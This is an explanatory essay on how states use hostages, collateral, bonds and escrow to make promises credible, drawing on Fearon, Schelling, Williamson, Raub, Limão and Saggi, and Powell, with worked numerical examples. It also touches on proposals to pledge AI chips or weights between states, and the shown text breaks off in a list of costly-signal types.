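# Hostages, collateral and escrow as guarantees of promises between states

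## Why states hand over valuables to make their promises believed

Since antiquity, governments that distrust one another have secured agreements by handing over something they would hate to lose, which the other side holds until the promise is kept. Rulers have given sons, nobles, jewels, towns and provinces. Modern governments have placed money and nuclear material within each other's reach, and some researchers now propose doing the same with the computers that run artificial intelligence. Anything of value that a state puts up to secure a promise is called a *pledge*.

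In the 1748 *Treaty of Aix la Chapelle*, Britain promised France hostages as a guarantee that it would return captured territory. Britain had taken Cape Breton, an island off the Atlantic coast of Canada, from France, and France had overrun much of the Low Countries, which belonged to Britain's allies. Under the preliminary terms, both sides were to return their conquests at the same time. But France could leave the Low Countries within six weeks, while nobody could fix a date for a handover in America, so France would finish first and then have nothing left to hold back. Under Article IX, George II therefore undertook to send the French king "two persons of rank and consideration", who would remain in France as hostages until reliable news came that Britain had restored Cape Breton and its other conquests in the East and West Indies.

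This case has most of the parts of a pledge arrangement. Britain, which promised to return the island, was the *giver*; the two men were the pledge; and France, which had custody of them, was the *holder*. The return rule was that the men went home when the news arrived. Article IX has no *trigger*, a finding or signal that starts the penalty, and without a deadline it is hard to say on what day Britain would have been in default. It also has no rule for *forfeiture*, the loss of the pledge after a breach, whether somebody else receives it or somebody destroys it. Custom filled this gap. The Swiss jurist Vattel, whose *Law of Nations* appeared ten years later, wrote that if the giver defaults, the holder may keep a hostage captive but may not kill him. According to Vattel, the two men lived at court and in Paris on their word of honour, more like ministers of their country than prisoners.

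### The commitment problem

Private parties in the position of Britain and France would sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it. States have no court above them that can compel performance. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why the lack of such a court should lead to war, since on the face of it two states that know war is expensive ought to be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting.

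An example with invented numbers illustrates Fearon's reasoning. Suppose two states, A and B, are disputing a territory worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 10, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40, which means any split that gives A between 40 and 60. In general, if A would win with probability $p$, and war would cost the two states $c_A$ and $c_B$ as shares of the territory's value, then any division that gives A a share between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$ is better for both than war.

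Fearon finds two reasons convincing for why states miss these deals. They may misjudge each other, because each has private information about its own strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot prove now that it will not. (He gives less weight to a third reason, disputes over indivisible things, which Powell (2006) later argued are also commitment problems.) A commitment problem can arise even when two states know each other's motives perfectly, because each can then see when the other will have a reason to cheat.

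Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because a dead man cannot retaliate. A and B are in the same position if striking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose the state that strikes first wins 65 times in 100. After subtracting the 10 it loses by fighting, a surprise attack is worth 55 to whichever side launches it, and no split of 100 gives both sides 55. Both would still do better with an even split than in a war where neither had the advantage of surprise, but neither would keep to the split. Fearon doubts that this often happens in so pure a form (he finds no leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914). He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages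 reduce the range of workable deals and so aggravate other causes of war.

A state may also doubt a rival's promise because it expects a *power shift*, a change in relative strength that makes breaking the promise more profitable than it was when the rival made it. A rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises once it is stronger, so a declining rival may prefer to fight early.

Fearon's remaining type of commitment problem concerns territory that strengthens whoever holds it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because the Finns did not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that this may have contributed to a war that both sides wished to avoid. Although the islands were not a pledge, some pledges carry the same risk. A state that hands over a border fortress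 as security strengthens the recipient, which may then demand more.

### What a pledge adds

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) call a commitment credible if adversaries believe the state will uphold it. In game theory, adversaries believe this because keeping the promise will be rational when the time comes. A state that hands over something valuable as a pledge loses the pledge if it cheats. If this loss outweighs the gain from cheating, keeping the promise is rational, and the other side can rely on it without trusting the state's character.

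By that standard the 1748 arrangement looks weak, since two noblemen living comfortably in Paris can hardly have been worth as much to London as Cape Breton. They may have mattered more as a sign of good faith, and as a continuing embarrassment to Britain if it delayed returning the island.

Handing over a pledge also gives its holder a reason to cheat. The economist David Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, uses a rice sale as an example. A buyer orders a hundred bushels at ten dollars each, for delivery in a month. If somebody else then offers him rice at eight dollars, he will want to back out, so the seller asks for a deposit. But a seller who has the deposit can keep it and sell the rice to another customer. Having the seller pay a deposit instead gives the buyer the same temptation. Friedman's solution is for the buyer to leave his eldest son with the seller. The son is precious to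 the buyer and of no use to the seller, so the buyer has a reason to keep his promise and the seller gains nothing by cheating.

In both of Friedman's stories in which someone hands over a hostage, the giver's side breaks its promise because the holder has overestimated how much that side cares about the pledge. In one, a Norse myth, a god puts his hand in a wolf's mouth. In the other, an English baron gives a son as security for the surrender of a castle.

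When each side fears the other, both can give pledges. In 168 BC Perseus, king of Macedon, made an alliance against Rome with Genthius, king of Illyria, and promised him money. *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World* describes the historian Polybius's account of the steps as the fullest surviving description of a hostage exchange. Perseus accepted the preliminary terms. Genthius swore his oath and sent hostages. Perseus then swore his own oath, accepted the Illyrian hostages and sent Macedonian ones in return. He released the money only after these steps. The order seems sensible because each king already held the other's hostages before the most portable and tempting item was handed over.

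### Who holds the pledge, and who gets it after a breach

Four words for pledges recur in the literature, and writers use them loosely. Two questions keep them apart.

| Term | Who holds the pledge? | Who gets it after a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostage: a person | Usually the other party | The holder keeps the person, and normally gains little by it |
| Collateral: an asset that secures a debt or promise | The other party, or the giver itself under a deed | The other party, which may keep or sell it |
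| Bond: a sum deposited in advance | The other party or an agreed depositary | Whoever the agreement names; the giver loses it in any case |
| Escrow: custody by a third party | The third party | Whoever the rules name, or nobody if the custodian destroys it |

The categories overlap. Escrow is an answer to the first question only, so both bonds and collateral can be held in escrow. Economists also use *hostage* more broadly, for any asset that serves the same purpose as the eldest son in Friedman's example.

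A pledge is harder to collect when the creditor does not already hold it. Vattel distinguishes a town that a state puts into its creditor's hands from one that it merely assigns by deed, which he calls a mortgage. The house of Savoy mortgaged the Vaud, now part of western Switzerland, to the cantons of Bern and Fribourg, and did not pay. The cantons had only a deed, so in practice their security was a right to go to war. They sent soldiers to collect, the duke fought back, and the cantons won and kept the territory.

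Handing over a pledge puts the giver at risk. Vattel says the holder must look after the pledge, return it as soon as the giver has performed, and not keep it to enforce some other claim. He adds that holders break these rules so often, on so many pretexts, that handing over towns is very imprudent. A holder who wants the asset for itself is like Friedman's rice seller on a larger scale. Escrow, which Patell and Guest define as an independent third party holding assets for two or more contracting parties, is an attempt to avoid this problem. It helps if the third party is in fact independent and can resist both sides.

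### Given, seized or threatened

Hostages in medieval Europe "were given, not taken", according to the description of the historian Adam Kosto's book *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012). The word now means almost the reverse, and pledged money and other assets are similarly confused with seized ones. A state that gives a pledge chooses to risk something it values, and both sides know beforehand what will bring it back. A state that freezes a rival's property after a quarrel has leverage, but the rival has promised nothing. Evidence from seizures can therefore show how much a loss hurts, but not whether a pledge made anyone believe a promise.

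Vattel had to defend this distinction against other jurists. They argued that since a sovereign may sometimes seize another state's subjects to obtain justice, he may also keep a hostage over a new grievance after the original promise is fulfilled. Vattel replied that the hostage was within reach only because of the treaty, and that nobody could safely give hostages if holders reasoned this way. The case is less clear when a central bank keeps reserves in a foreign capital for convenience. The bank puts the money there freely, but it agrees only to custody, not forfeiture, so if the host government later freezes the money, the case belongs with seizures.

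A state that threatens force must take new and costly action after a breach, and its opponent may doubt that it will. The holder of a pledge need only refuse to return it. This difference is less clear with human hostages, because killing a hostage is itself violence. In principle, the medieval guarantee rested on a threat to the hostage's life, although holders rarely carried out executions.

### Two meanings of "replacing coercion"

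Someone who hopes that pledges could replace coercion may mean that nobody uses force after a breach, and that the only penalty is that the holder keeps the money or the custodian destroys the asset. They may instead mean that no force backs the arrangement at all, so the pledge stays out of the giver's reach without an army to guard it. The second condition is stronger and much harder to meet.

We can usually tell which claim a case supports by asking who could take the asset back. In 1748, France could have punished a British default without force by refusing to send two hostages home. But Britain could have recovered them against French wishes only by raiding Paris, and the French army helped deter that. The case therefore supports only the weaker claim, and the Vaud mortgage supports neither.

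Escrow is not a full guarantee either. Patell and Guest point out that a state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be strong enough to take its deposit back from the custodian. They propose, as a partial remedy, that the custodian destroy the deposit as soon as it notices an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike the victim and the custodian at the same time. This makes cheating harder, but it still depends on the custodian noticing in time.

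The newest proposals involve artificial intelligence. An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities through training, an automated process that adjusts a vast set of numbers, called *weights*, until the program performs well. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model. Training and running a model both take *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. A state could place chips abroad as a pledge, as states once did with nobles. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might keep using such chips remotely while the host country kept the ability to seize or destroy them, though they class the idea as speculative. Weights would be a more unusual pledge, because a state can hand over a copy and keep the original. An *AI enforcer* would be an AI system that states authorise by treaty to judge whether they have complied and to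 control the penalties, so the same system would decide when a pledge was forfeited and hold the pledge. No treaty-enforcing AI exists. If states built one, it would run on chips in a building on some state's territory, so they would have to consider who could seize the building as well as who could take back the pledge.

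## When a pledge makes a promise credible: the economic theory

Economists have worked out how large a pledge must be to outweigh the gain from cheating. They started from the more general question of why anyone would gain by limiting their own freedom of action.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that a bargainer's power over an opponent may depend on the power to bind himself. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, she has to accept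 it.

This buyer binds himself to get a bigger share, but people also bind themselves so that a deal can happen at all, which is what a pledge is for. Schelling points out that corporations have the legal privilege of being sued, which is useful to them because lenders would be wary of a company they could not sue. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but nothing would hold him to that promise once he was free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, do such a thing in front of the kidnapper, who then holds the secret as a pledge. For states, Schelling gives the example of two countries that want to agree not to make military use of an island and may have to destroy its usefulness to make the agreement hold. He also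 notes that states used to exchange hostages.

### What the giver gains by posting a pledge

The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to ordinary commerce. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), he distinguished threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage over a rival, from commitments that support an exchange, and he considered commitments the more fundamental subject. In his model, as he later set it out in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), a buyer orders a product that a supplier can make cheaply only by first paying for specialised equipment. If the buyer cancels, the equipment is worth nothing to anyone else.

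In an invented example, the equipment costs 15, and making the product then costs another 20. When the buyer places the order, he knows only that the product will be worth between 0 and 100 to him, with every value equally likely. Once the supplier has bought the equipment, making the product is worthwhile whenever its value to the buyer turns out to be more than 20.

Suppose first that there is no pledge, and the buyer pays only if he takes delivery. The supplier has to charge 50 to break even. At that price the buyer confirms half of the time, and the supplier earns 30 above its production cost when he does, so on average it recovers the 15 it spent on equipment. But the buyer cancels whenever the product is worth between 20 and 50 to him, even though it is worth more than the 20 it costs to produce. His average gain is 12.5.

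Now suppose the buyer posts a pledge of 15, which goes to the supplier if he cancels. The supplier can cut its price to 35, because it gets its 15 back whatever happens, either as a margin on the sale or as the forfeited pledge. The buyer confirms whenever the product is worth more than 20 to him. If it is worth 25, he loses 10 by taking it at 35, but he would lose 15 by cancelling. His average gain rises to 17, as much as the two sides could make as a single firm.

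In symbols, let $k$ be the cost of the equipment, $v$ the cost of production, $h$ the value of the pledge to the buyer and $\alpha$ the fraction of this value that the supplier gets on forfeiture. The buyer confirms when the product is worth more than $m = P - h$, where $P$ is the price at which the supplier breaks even:

$$P = v + \frac{k - m\alpha h}{1 - m}$$

The formula measures money on a scale from 0 to 1, so $m$ is also the chance of cancellation. If $h = k$ and $\alpha = 1$, the price is $v + k$, and the buyer cancels only when the product is worth less than it costs to make.

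In this model the supplier always breaks even, so the buyer who posts the pledge gets all of its benefit, which helps explain why anyone would volunteer one. While negotiating, the buyer wants to offer a full pledge, because the supplier charges a higher price to cover any shortfall. Once he has signed, he would prefer the pledge to be as small as possible. A state that wants concessions from a suspicious rival is in much the same position.

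### How large the pledge must be

Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009) surveys research by sociologists and game theorists on pledges, much of it by him and co-authors such as Jeroen Weesie. It starts from the trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to honour that trust.

Suppose state A is considering withdrawing its troops from a border province in return for state B's promise to stay out. If A keeps its troops there, nothing changes and both get 0. If A withdraws and B keeps its promise, A gains 4 and B gains 2. If A withdraws and B marches in, B gains 5 and A loses 6. Once A has withdrawn, B would do better to march in. A can see this, so it keeps its troops in place, and both miss a deal that would have helped them.

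Raub then adds an earlier move, in which B may post a pledge that it loses if it abuses A's trust. If the pledge is worth $H$ to B, marching in gives B $5 - H$, which is less than the 2 it gets from keeping its promise if $H$ is more than 3. B will then keep its promise, and A can safely withdraw. In general, the pledge must be worth more to the giver than its gain from breach, $G$, which here is $5 - 2 = 3$. B has a reason to post the pledge only because A will refuse to withdraw without one.

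In this simple version, B is certain to lose its pledge if it cheats. In practice a breach may go undetected, or the holder may detect it and do nothing. Let $p$ be the chance that somebody detects a breach, and $q$ the chance that forfeiture then goes ahead. A giver that cheats gains $G$ and can expect to lose $p \times q \times H$ on average. It does at least as well by keeping its promise if

$$p \times q \times H \geq G.$$

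With $G = 3$, $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.8$, a breach leads to forfeiture 60% of the time, so $H$ must be at least $3 / 0.6 = 5$. If inspectors caught only 30% of breaches ($p = 0.3$), the pledge would have to be worth at least 12.5. Good inspection therefore lets states use smaller pledges, and a pledge adds little credibility to a promise that nobody can check.

$H$ is the value of the pledge to the giver, regardless of its market price, and the holder can only estimate it. The holder can easily misjudge it, as King Stephen did when he accepted the English baron's son as a hostage. Stephen's $q$ was also low. According to Friedman, he threatened to kill the boy after the father broke the bargain, but he had come to like him and could not do it. By then he also had nothing to gain from the killing. Friedman suggests that Stephen might have had a better chance of winning his war if he had been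 the kind of man who carries out such threats, because the father might then have kept his word.

The condition also treats $G$ as fixed, although a power shift can raise it, and assumes that the giver cares only about the average outcome. A government that strongly dislikes the risk of a large loss would keep its promise with a somewhat smaller pledge at stake, while a reckless government might need a larger one.

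### Deterring, compensating and signalling

The size condition concerns only deterrence, which Raub calls the binding effect. He distinguishes two other ways a pledge can lead someone to trust the giver.

A pledge can also compensate the victim. In the example of the border province, A gains 4 if B keeps its promise and loses 6 if B breaks it. Suppose A isn't sure it has judged B's motives correctly. Without compensation, A should withdraw only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that B will keep its promise. Now suppose B has posted a pledge that is also worth 5 to A, and that A would receive it after 60% of breaches. A's expected loss from a breach falls from 6 to 3, so A should withdraw if it thinks the chance of B keeping its promise is at least about 43%.

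Raub shows that compensation becomes necessary if there is a high enough risk that things will go wrong even when the giver is honest. One of his examples is an employer who pays to train a new employee. The employee might leave for a better job, but he might also fall ill, which no deterrent can prevent. Compensation also seems to matter a good deal to people who play these games in laboratories.

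Signalling is the subtlest of the three effects. In Raub's more elaborate model, some givers have an opportunity to cheat and others do not, and the other side cannot tell them apart. A pledge can reveal which kind a giver is if posting it costs less for those who cannot cheat. This cost comes from tying up the asset and running the arrangement, and the giver bears it even if the pledge is returned. A new employee who buys a house near his workplace posts a pledge of this sort. If he neither has nor expects an outside offer, being tied to the area does him little harm. If he hopes to move on to a better job, it weakens his bargaining position with the next employer. His current employer can therefore learn something about his intentions from the purchase, even though it gets nothing from the house.

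A state might send a similar signal by depositing its gold abroad. A government secretly preparing for war needs its gold at home to buy arms, so it gives up more by making the deposit than a peaceful government does. If the difference is large enough, only the peaceful government will offer the deposit. But if the pledge is large enough to deter either kind of government from attacking, and both are able to post it, both may do so. The other side then learns nothing about the government's intentions, although it has less reason to worry about them.

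### Should the holder receive the pledge or destroy it?

The giver loses $H$ whether the holder keeps a forfeited pledge or destroys it, so the pledge's value to the holder does not affect deterrence. That value does matter to a holder who expects some breaches. In the example of the buyer and supplier, suppose the buyer posts something worth 15 to him and nothing to the supplier. The supplier now gets nothing when the buyer cancels, so it has to charge 40 instead of 35. The buyer's average gain is about 13, compared with 17 if the supplier values the pledge fully and 12.5 if there is no pledge. On these numbers, most of the pledge's benefit to the buyer comes from compensating the supplier.

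This makes money look like the ideal pledge, and Williamson says so before giving his reasons for doubt. His best-known example seems to favor a pledge that the holder doesn't want. A king who cherishes two daughters equally, and has to send one as a hostage, should send the ugly one. Either would show that he is serious, but the foreign court has less reason to keep a princess whom nobody there wants to marry. Writers often conclude from this that a good hostage is dear to the giver and of little use to the holder. Williamson applies this rule only to screening, where the pledge distinguishes good risks from bad ones and nobody expects to forfeit it. If the holder fears a later breach, Williamson thinks the princess's value to the holder does matter.

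A further weakness of a pledge that is useless to its holder is that the holder may sell it back after a breach. Suppose B has marched into the province, and A holds something worth 5 to B and nothing to A. A would gain nothing by destroying it, while B would pay to have it back. If they settle on a ransom of 2, cheating has cost B only 2, and B still gains overall. B can foresee this, so the threat works only if the destruction is automatic or A cares enough about its reputation to refuse the ransom. A pledge that A values at 5 doesn't have this problem, because A will not sell it back for less.

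The argument so far favours pledges that the holder would like to own, but such a holder may keep the pledge without waiting for a breach.

### When the holder would rather keep the pledge

Suppose B has kept its promise and asks for its pledge back. Let the pledge be worth $\alpha H$ to A, the holder, so that $\alpha$ is 1 for cash and close to 0 for somebody else's son. If A refuses to return it, A gains $\alpha H$ but loses whatever it values in the rest of the relationship. B may end the agreement or retaliate, and other states may stop trusting A with anything. Call this loss $L$. A will return the pledge if $\alpha H$ is no greater than $L$. Together with the size condition, this puts the pledge between two limits:

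$$\frac{G}{p \times q} \leq H \leq \frac{L}{\alpha}$$

In the running example, $H$ has to be at least 5. If A would lose only 2 by keeping the pledge, B cannot safely post cash, because A would keep any amount above 2. B could instead post something worth 5 to B and at most 2 to A. If the pledge is useless to A, the upper limit disappears. This is the reasoning behind the eldest son in Friedman's rice sale and the king's choice of daughter.

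Pledges that are worthless to the holder may be harder to find between rival states than between merchants, because a state may well gain from its rival's losses, while a rice seller gains nothing from his customer's grief. If B pledges a warship, A benefits from keeping it out of B's fleet even if A cannot sail it. A still benefits if it destroys the ship, so requiring the holder to destroy a forfeited pledge does not entirely remove the temptation to claim it.

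Another solution is for each side to hold a pledge from the other, which works well when the pledges are people but badly when they are money. Suppose A and B each have 3 to gain from cheating, and each holds a pledge that the other values at $H$. Refusing to return a pledge is hard to hide, so we can assume that a cheat always loses its own. The cheat then loses $H$ but gains 3 plus $\alpha H$, where $\alpha H$ is what the pledge it holds is worth to it. Both sides will keep their promises if $H$ is at least $3 / (1 - \alpha)$. For hostages who are worth nothing to their holder ($\alpha = 0$), this is 3, but the required pledge grows without limit as $\alpha$ rises towards 1. If the two sides exchange equal sums of cash ($\alpha = 1$), the exchange doesn't deter cheating, because a cheat keeps the other's money in place of its own.

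A third party solves this problem, because a cheat then loses its own deposit without gaining the other side's. Equal sums of cash are enough if the custodian is honest, but Schelling's example of the house buyer shows how that might fail. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the person who took the buyer's bet a modest sum to cancel it. If that person refuses, the seller will sell the house for $16,000 and he will collect nothing on the bet, so he does better to accept. The seller therefore bargains with him instead of with the buyer. In the same way, a state about to forfeit a deposit worth 5 would pay a custodian up to 5 to return it.

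Schelling suggests making the bet with so many people that renegotiating with all of them would be impractical. He also imagines institutions that specialise in such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. Such an escrow agent must stand to lose more by renegotiating once than any client would pay it to do so. This condition is hard to meet when powerful states make large deposits.

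### Honest mistakes and false accusations

Many promises are about things that nobody can observe directly, so a giver can keep its promise and still lose its pledge, even if the holder is honest. Everything above assumes this does not happen. Schelling gives the example of an employee who promises not to steal from the stock. The employer cannot watch him all day, so they may have to agree that a certain amount of missing stock counts as theft. Sooner or later stock will go missing for some other reason, and the employee could lose his pledge without having stolen anything.

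Let $f$ be the chance that a giver who has kept its promise is nevertheless found in breach. Honesty now carries an expected loss of $f \times q \times H$, so it is less attractive than before, and the size condition becomes

$$(p - f) \times q \times H \geq G.$$

With a 10% rate of false findings, the required pledge in the example rises from 5 to about 5.8. The more serious effect is that B may refuse to post a pledge at all. B gains only 2 from the agreement, so it will refuse if it expects to lose more than 2 through mistakes. With $f = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, B would accept any pledge up to 25, well above the 5.8 needed. If $f$ were 0.4, the pledge would have to be worth at least 10.7 to deter B, but B would refuse to post anything worth more than 6.25, so no pledge would work.

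Raub reaches a similar result in his own model, where a pledge can be too valuable only if an honest giver might lose it. If only a breach could lead to forfeiture, a reliable giver could safely pledge its whole treasury.

The holder may also deliberately engineer a reason to keep the pledge. Williamson calls this contrived cancellation, and it is his main reason for thinking that a cash deposit may not be ideal. A supplier that holds a deposit can withhold information, or follow the letter of the contract while being as unhelpful as possible, until the buyer has little choice but to cancel. Such tricks are expensive to detect and prove. The supplier might even buy cheaper equipment while claiming to have bought the specialised kind, then use a technicality to keep the deposit. A buyer who foresees this will insist on better terms in advance, so suspicion alone reduces the benefit of the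 pledge.

Written rules are of limited help. Williamson thinks that complex contracts inevitably leave gaps and that the parties will haggle over them. He suggests arbitration by knowledgeable third parties, or an arrangement in which both sides put specialised assets at risk. For states, the best safeguard is probably for someone other than the pledge's holder to decide whether there has been a breach, provided that they gain nothing from the forfeiture.

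### Bonds between large and small trading countries

Nuno Limão and Kamal Saggi apply this kind of reasoning to states in their work on trade agreements. If a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) breaks its commitments and ignores a ruling against it, the injured member may raise its own tariffs in return. This works poorly for a small country. When a large country taxes an import, foreign sellers have to cut their prices and so pay part of the tax. A small country buys too little to move the world price, so its tariff mostly hurts its own consumers.

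*Size Inequality, Coordination Externalities and International Trade Agreements* (Limão and Saggi, 2011) models one large country that trades with several small ones whose combined size equals its own. Acting together, the small countries could hurt the large one as much as it could hurt them. But each sets its own tariff and ignores the benefit to the others, so their combined retaliation is too mild. Ten Asian countries were in a similar position in 2009, when they together bought 13% of US exports but had a median share of only 1.3%. Under an agreement that relies on tariff threats alone, the large country may end up with higher tariffs than the small ones.

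Limão and Saggi therefore consider bonds. Before trading, each country deposits a sum with its partners. Countries that keep the agreement get their deposits back at the end of the period. A country that raises its tariffs loses its deposit and has to return its partners' deposits before cooperation can resume. The smallest sufficient bond equals the country's gain from cheating for one period. This is the size condition when detection and forfeiture are certain. A large country has more to gain from raising its tariffs, so it has to post more than all the small countries put together.

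Suppose the large country would gain 10 by cheating, and the future benefits of the agreement are worth 9 to it, so it would cheat if it had nothing else to lose. Each of four small countries would gain 1 by cheating, and the future benefits are worth 4.5 to each. The large country deposits 2.5 with each small country, or 10 in total, and each small country deposits 1 with the large country. If the large country then cheats and leaves the agreement, it gains 10 and keeps the small countries' 4, but loses its own deposit of 10 and the future benefits of 9, which leaves it 5 worse off.

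A small country has deposited only 1 itself and could run off with the 2.5, but it does better to stay because the future of the agreement is worth 4.5 to it. If that future were worth only 2, the country would take the money and leave, which is why Limão and Saggi derive an upper limit on the bond. In effect, the small countries can be trusted to hold the bond because they need the agreement more than the large country does.

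Limão and Saggi found in *Tariff Retaliation versus Financial Compensation in the Enforcement of International Trade Agreements* that an exchange of bonds between symmetric countries enforces an agreement no better than retaliatory tariffs. For example, two countries might each gain 10 by cheating and lose 9 if the agreement collapses. If each deposits 12 with the other, a country that cheats loses its own deposit but keeps the other's, so it is still 1 better off.

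A neutral custodian would change this, since a country that cheated would no longer keep the other side's deposit. In the 2006 working-paper version of the same study, Limão and Saggi conclude that bonds held by a third party work without the threat of tariffs, so they can help countries too small to retaliate. In 2002, Chile proposed such an escrow fund for its trade agreement with the United States.

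Fines are less useful than bonds because somebody has to make the offender pay. If the only way to do that is to threaten tariffs, fines add nothing to that threat. They do help when small countries are too poor to post bonds. Limão and Saggi show that the large country can then post a bond while the small ones promise to pay fines, which the large country is strong enough to collect. If the large country can't or won't post a bond, the agreement is no better than one that rests on tariff threats.

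The scheme is politically difficult because the country that most needs to post a bond is the one that does best without bonds, since it keeps its higher tariffs. Limão and Saggi suggest paying that country a lump sum to join, or letting it keep tariffs slightly above the ideal level. Developing countries had been asking for various financial remedies since the 1960s, but the WTO had not adopted them when Limão and Saggi wrote in 2011. Their model also favors bonds by assuming that every country sees, at the end of each period, what the others did, which rules out hidden breaches and false accusations. Tariffs are fairly easy to observe, but it is often harder to tell whether a state is keeping a promise that matters for security.

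### Does a state that can post a bond need one?

If two equal states can secure their promises by holding each other's money as bonds, they could have made believable promises without the bonds. Each bond has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating, or it will not deter. The holder will return it only if the future of the agreement is worth at least as much to the holder as the bond. That future must therefore be worth at least as much to the holder as the gain from cheating. Since the two states are equal, the same is true of the giver, so fear of losing the agreement would have been enough to keep the giver honest.

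The proof fails if we change any of its assumptions. If the states are unequal, the holder may value the agreement much more than the giver does, as in the trade example. If a third party holds the bond, or if the pledge is useless to the holder, its return no longer depends on how much the holder values the future. In all these cases, a pledge can support an agreement that the states could not otherwise keep.

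A looser version of the objection is that states already have plenty to lose from breaking their promises, such as trade and reputation. Sometimes they do. If these losses follow a breach as reliably as the loss of the pledge, they count towards the size condition in the same way. In the running example, the giver needs to have 5 at risk. If it would lose 2 in trade and goodwill after a breach, the pledge has to be worth only 3, and if it would lose 5 or more, no pledge is needed. Pledges are most useful when a state already has a fairly strong reason to keep its word, but not quite strong enough.

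Being able to afford a large deposit does not make a state trustworthy. A rich state may have a great deal to gain from cheating, and it may barely notice the loss of a sum that would ruin a smaller country. The states that cannot afford a deposit may be the ones that most need to be believed. Schelling makes the same point about a contractor who may fail to get a contract because he has no assets to pay damages if he loses a lawsuit.

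Some states can avoid the problem by splitting a promise into smaller ones. Schelling imagines two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Neither wants to go first, because the other might then back out. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment. A state that disarms in ten equal steps might likewise need to pledge only a tenth as much at a time, if its gain from cheating at each step is a tenth of the total. This won't work for a promise that a state can break all at once, such as a promise not to launch a surprise attack.

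## Whether a pledge can bind a state that expects to become much stronger

A pledge that outweighs the gain from cheating today may be far too small in ten years if the state that gave it grows much stronger. If the other state expects this, it may prefer to fight at once, even when both states are fully informed about each other's strength and aims, as the political scientist Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

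Suppose a rising state and a declining one are dividing a territory that yields 100 a year. The winner of a war would take all of it for good, but the fighting would permanently cut the yield to 80. This year each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40 a year to each. From next year the rising state would have an 80% chance of winning, so war would be worth 64 a year to it, and it would not settle for less. That leaves the declining state at most 36 a year, which is less than the 40 it can expect from fighting now.

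The rising state would like to buy peace, because war wastes 20 a year. But even if it handed over the whole 100 in the first year, the declining state would still attack if it were patient enough, because compared with fighting it would gain 60 once and lose 4 every year afterwards. The declining state needs a promise of at least 40 a year for ever, which would leave the rising state with 60 a year when it could get 64 by breaking the promise.

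In general, if the rising state's chance of winning increases by $\Delta$, and war destroys a fraction $d$ of the territory's value, sufficiently patient states will fight when

$$\Delta(1-d) > d.$$

Here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. In Powell's terms, the shift in power exceeds the surplus that peace would save. If the rising state's chance of winning grew only to 70%, the declining state could count on 44 a year and would wait.

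More information does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Powell points out that Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, so it became more willing to fight.

Powell also argues that Fearon's other commitment problems work the same way. A state that decides not to strike first gives its rival the chance to, which amounts to a shift in power. Territory that strengthens its owner can change hands peacefully in small steps, but a single concession, such as a mountain pass, may shift the balance too far. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the concession has to change the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make fighting certain.

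Shifts this large may be rare. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell concedes that such shifts in power may look implausible, partly because a state falling behind can spend more on arms. The strongest statistical evidence he cites comes from American state legislatures, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to reverse. Control of a legislature can change with a few seats, but it is less clear what would shift military power as abruptly.

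In the same survey, Powell notes that anything that increases what the rising state can commit to giving eases the problem, and mentions foreign aid and access to capital markets. A pledge could do the same. In the example, the rising state gains only 4 a year by breaking its promise, so a pledge worth 5 a year to it would be enough. The pledge has to cover only the part of the power shift that exceeds the surplus from peace. But if the rising state became certain to win, it would gain 20 a year by breaking its promise, and if war also stopped doing any damage, it would gain 40.

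### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest consider a case close to that extreme. Some writers think that powerful AI could give the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. Rivals might fear that the United States would then end their existence as independent states, which Patell and Guest call *trampling*, and might start a preventive war. They are not sure that such an advantage is possible, since its owner would have to limit the harm from a retaliatory attack, but a rival that believes it is possible might still attack.

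They ask how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse its power over others, and see two main obstacles: the power shift itself and what they call *type shift*. Type shift means that a government's intentions may change, because new leaders take office or because the old ones become more ambitious as dominance becomes achievable.

Following the political scientist Kai Quek, they distinguish four kinds of cost that a state can use to make a promise more believable:

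- *Tying hands* means arranging to pay a cost later if, and only if, the state breaks its promise. A president might promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would be angry if he did not.
- A *sunk cost* is one that the state pays now and never recovers. Part of the cost of mobilising troops is of this kind.
- An *instalment cost* is one that the state will pay later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad.
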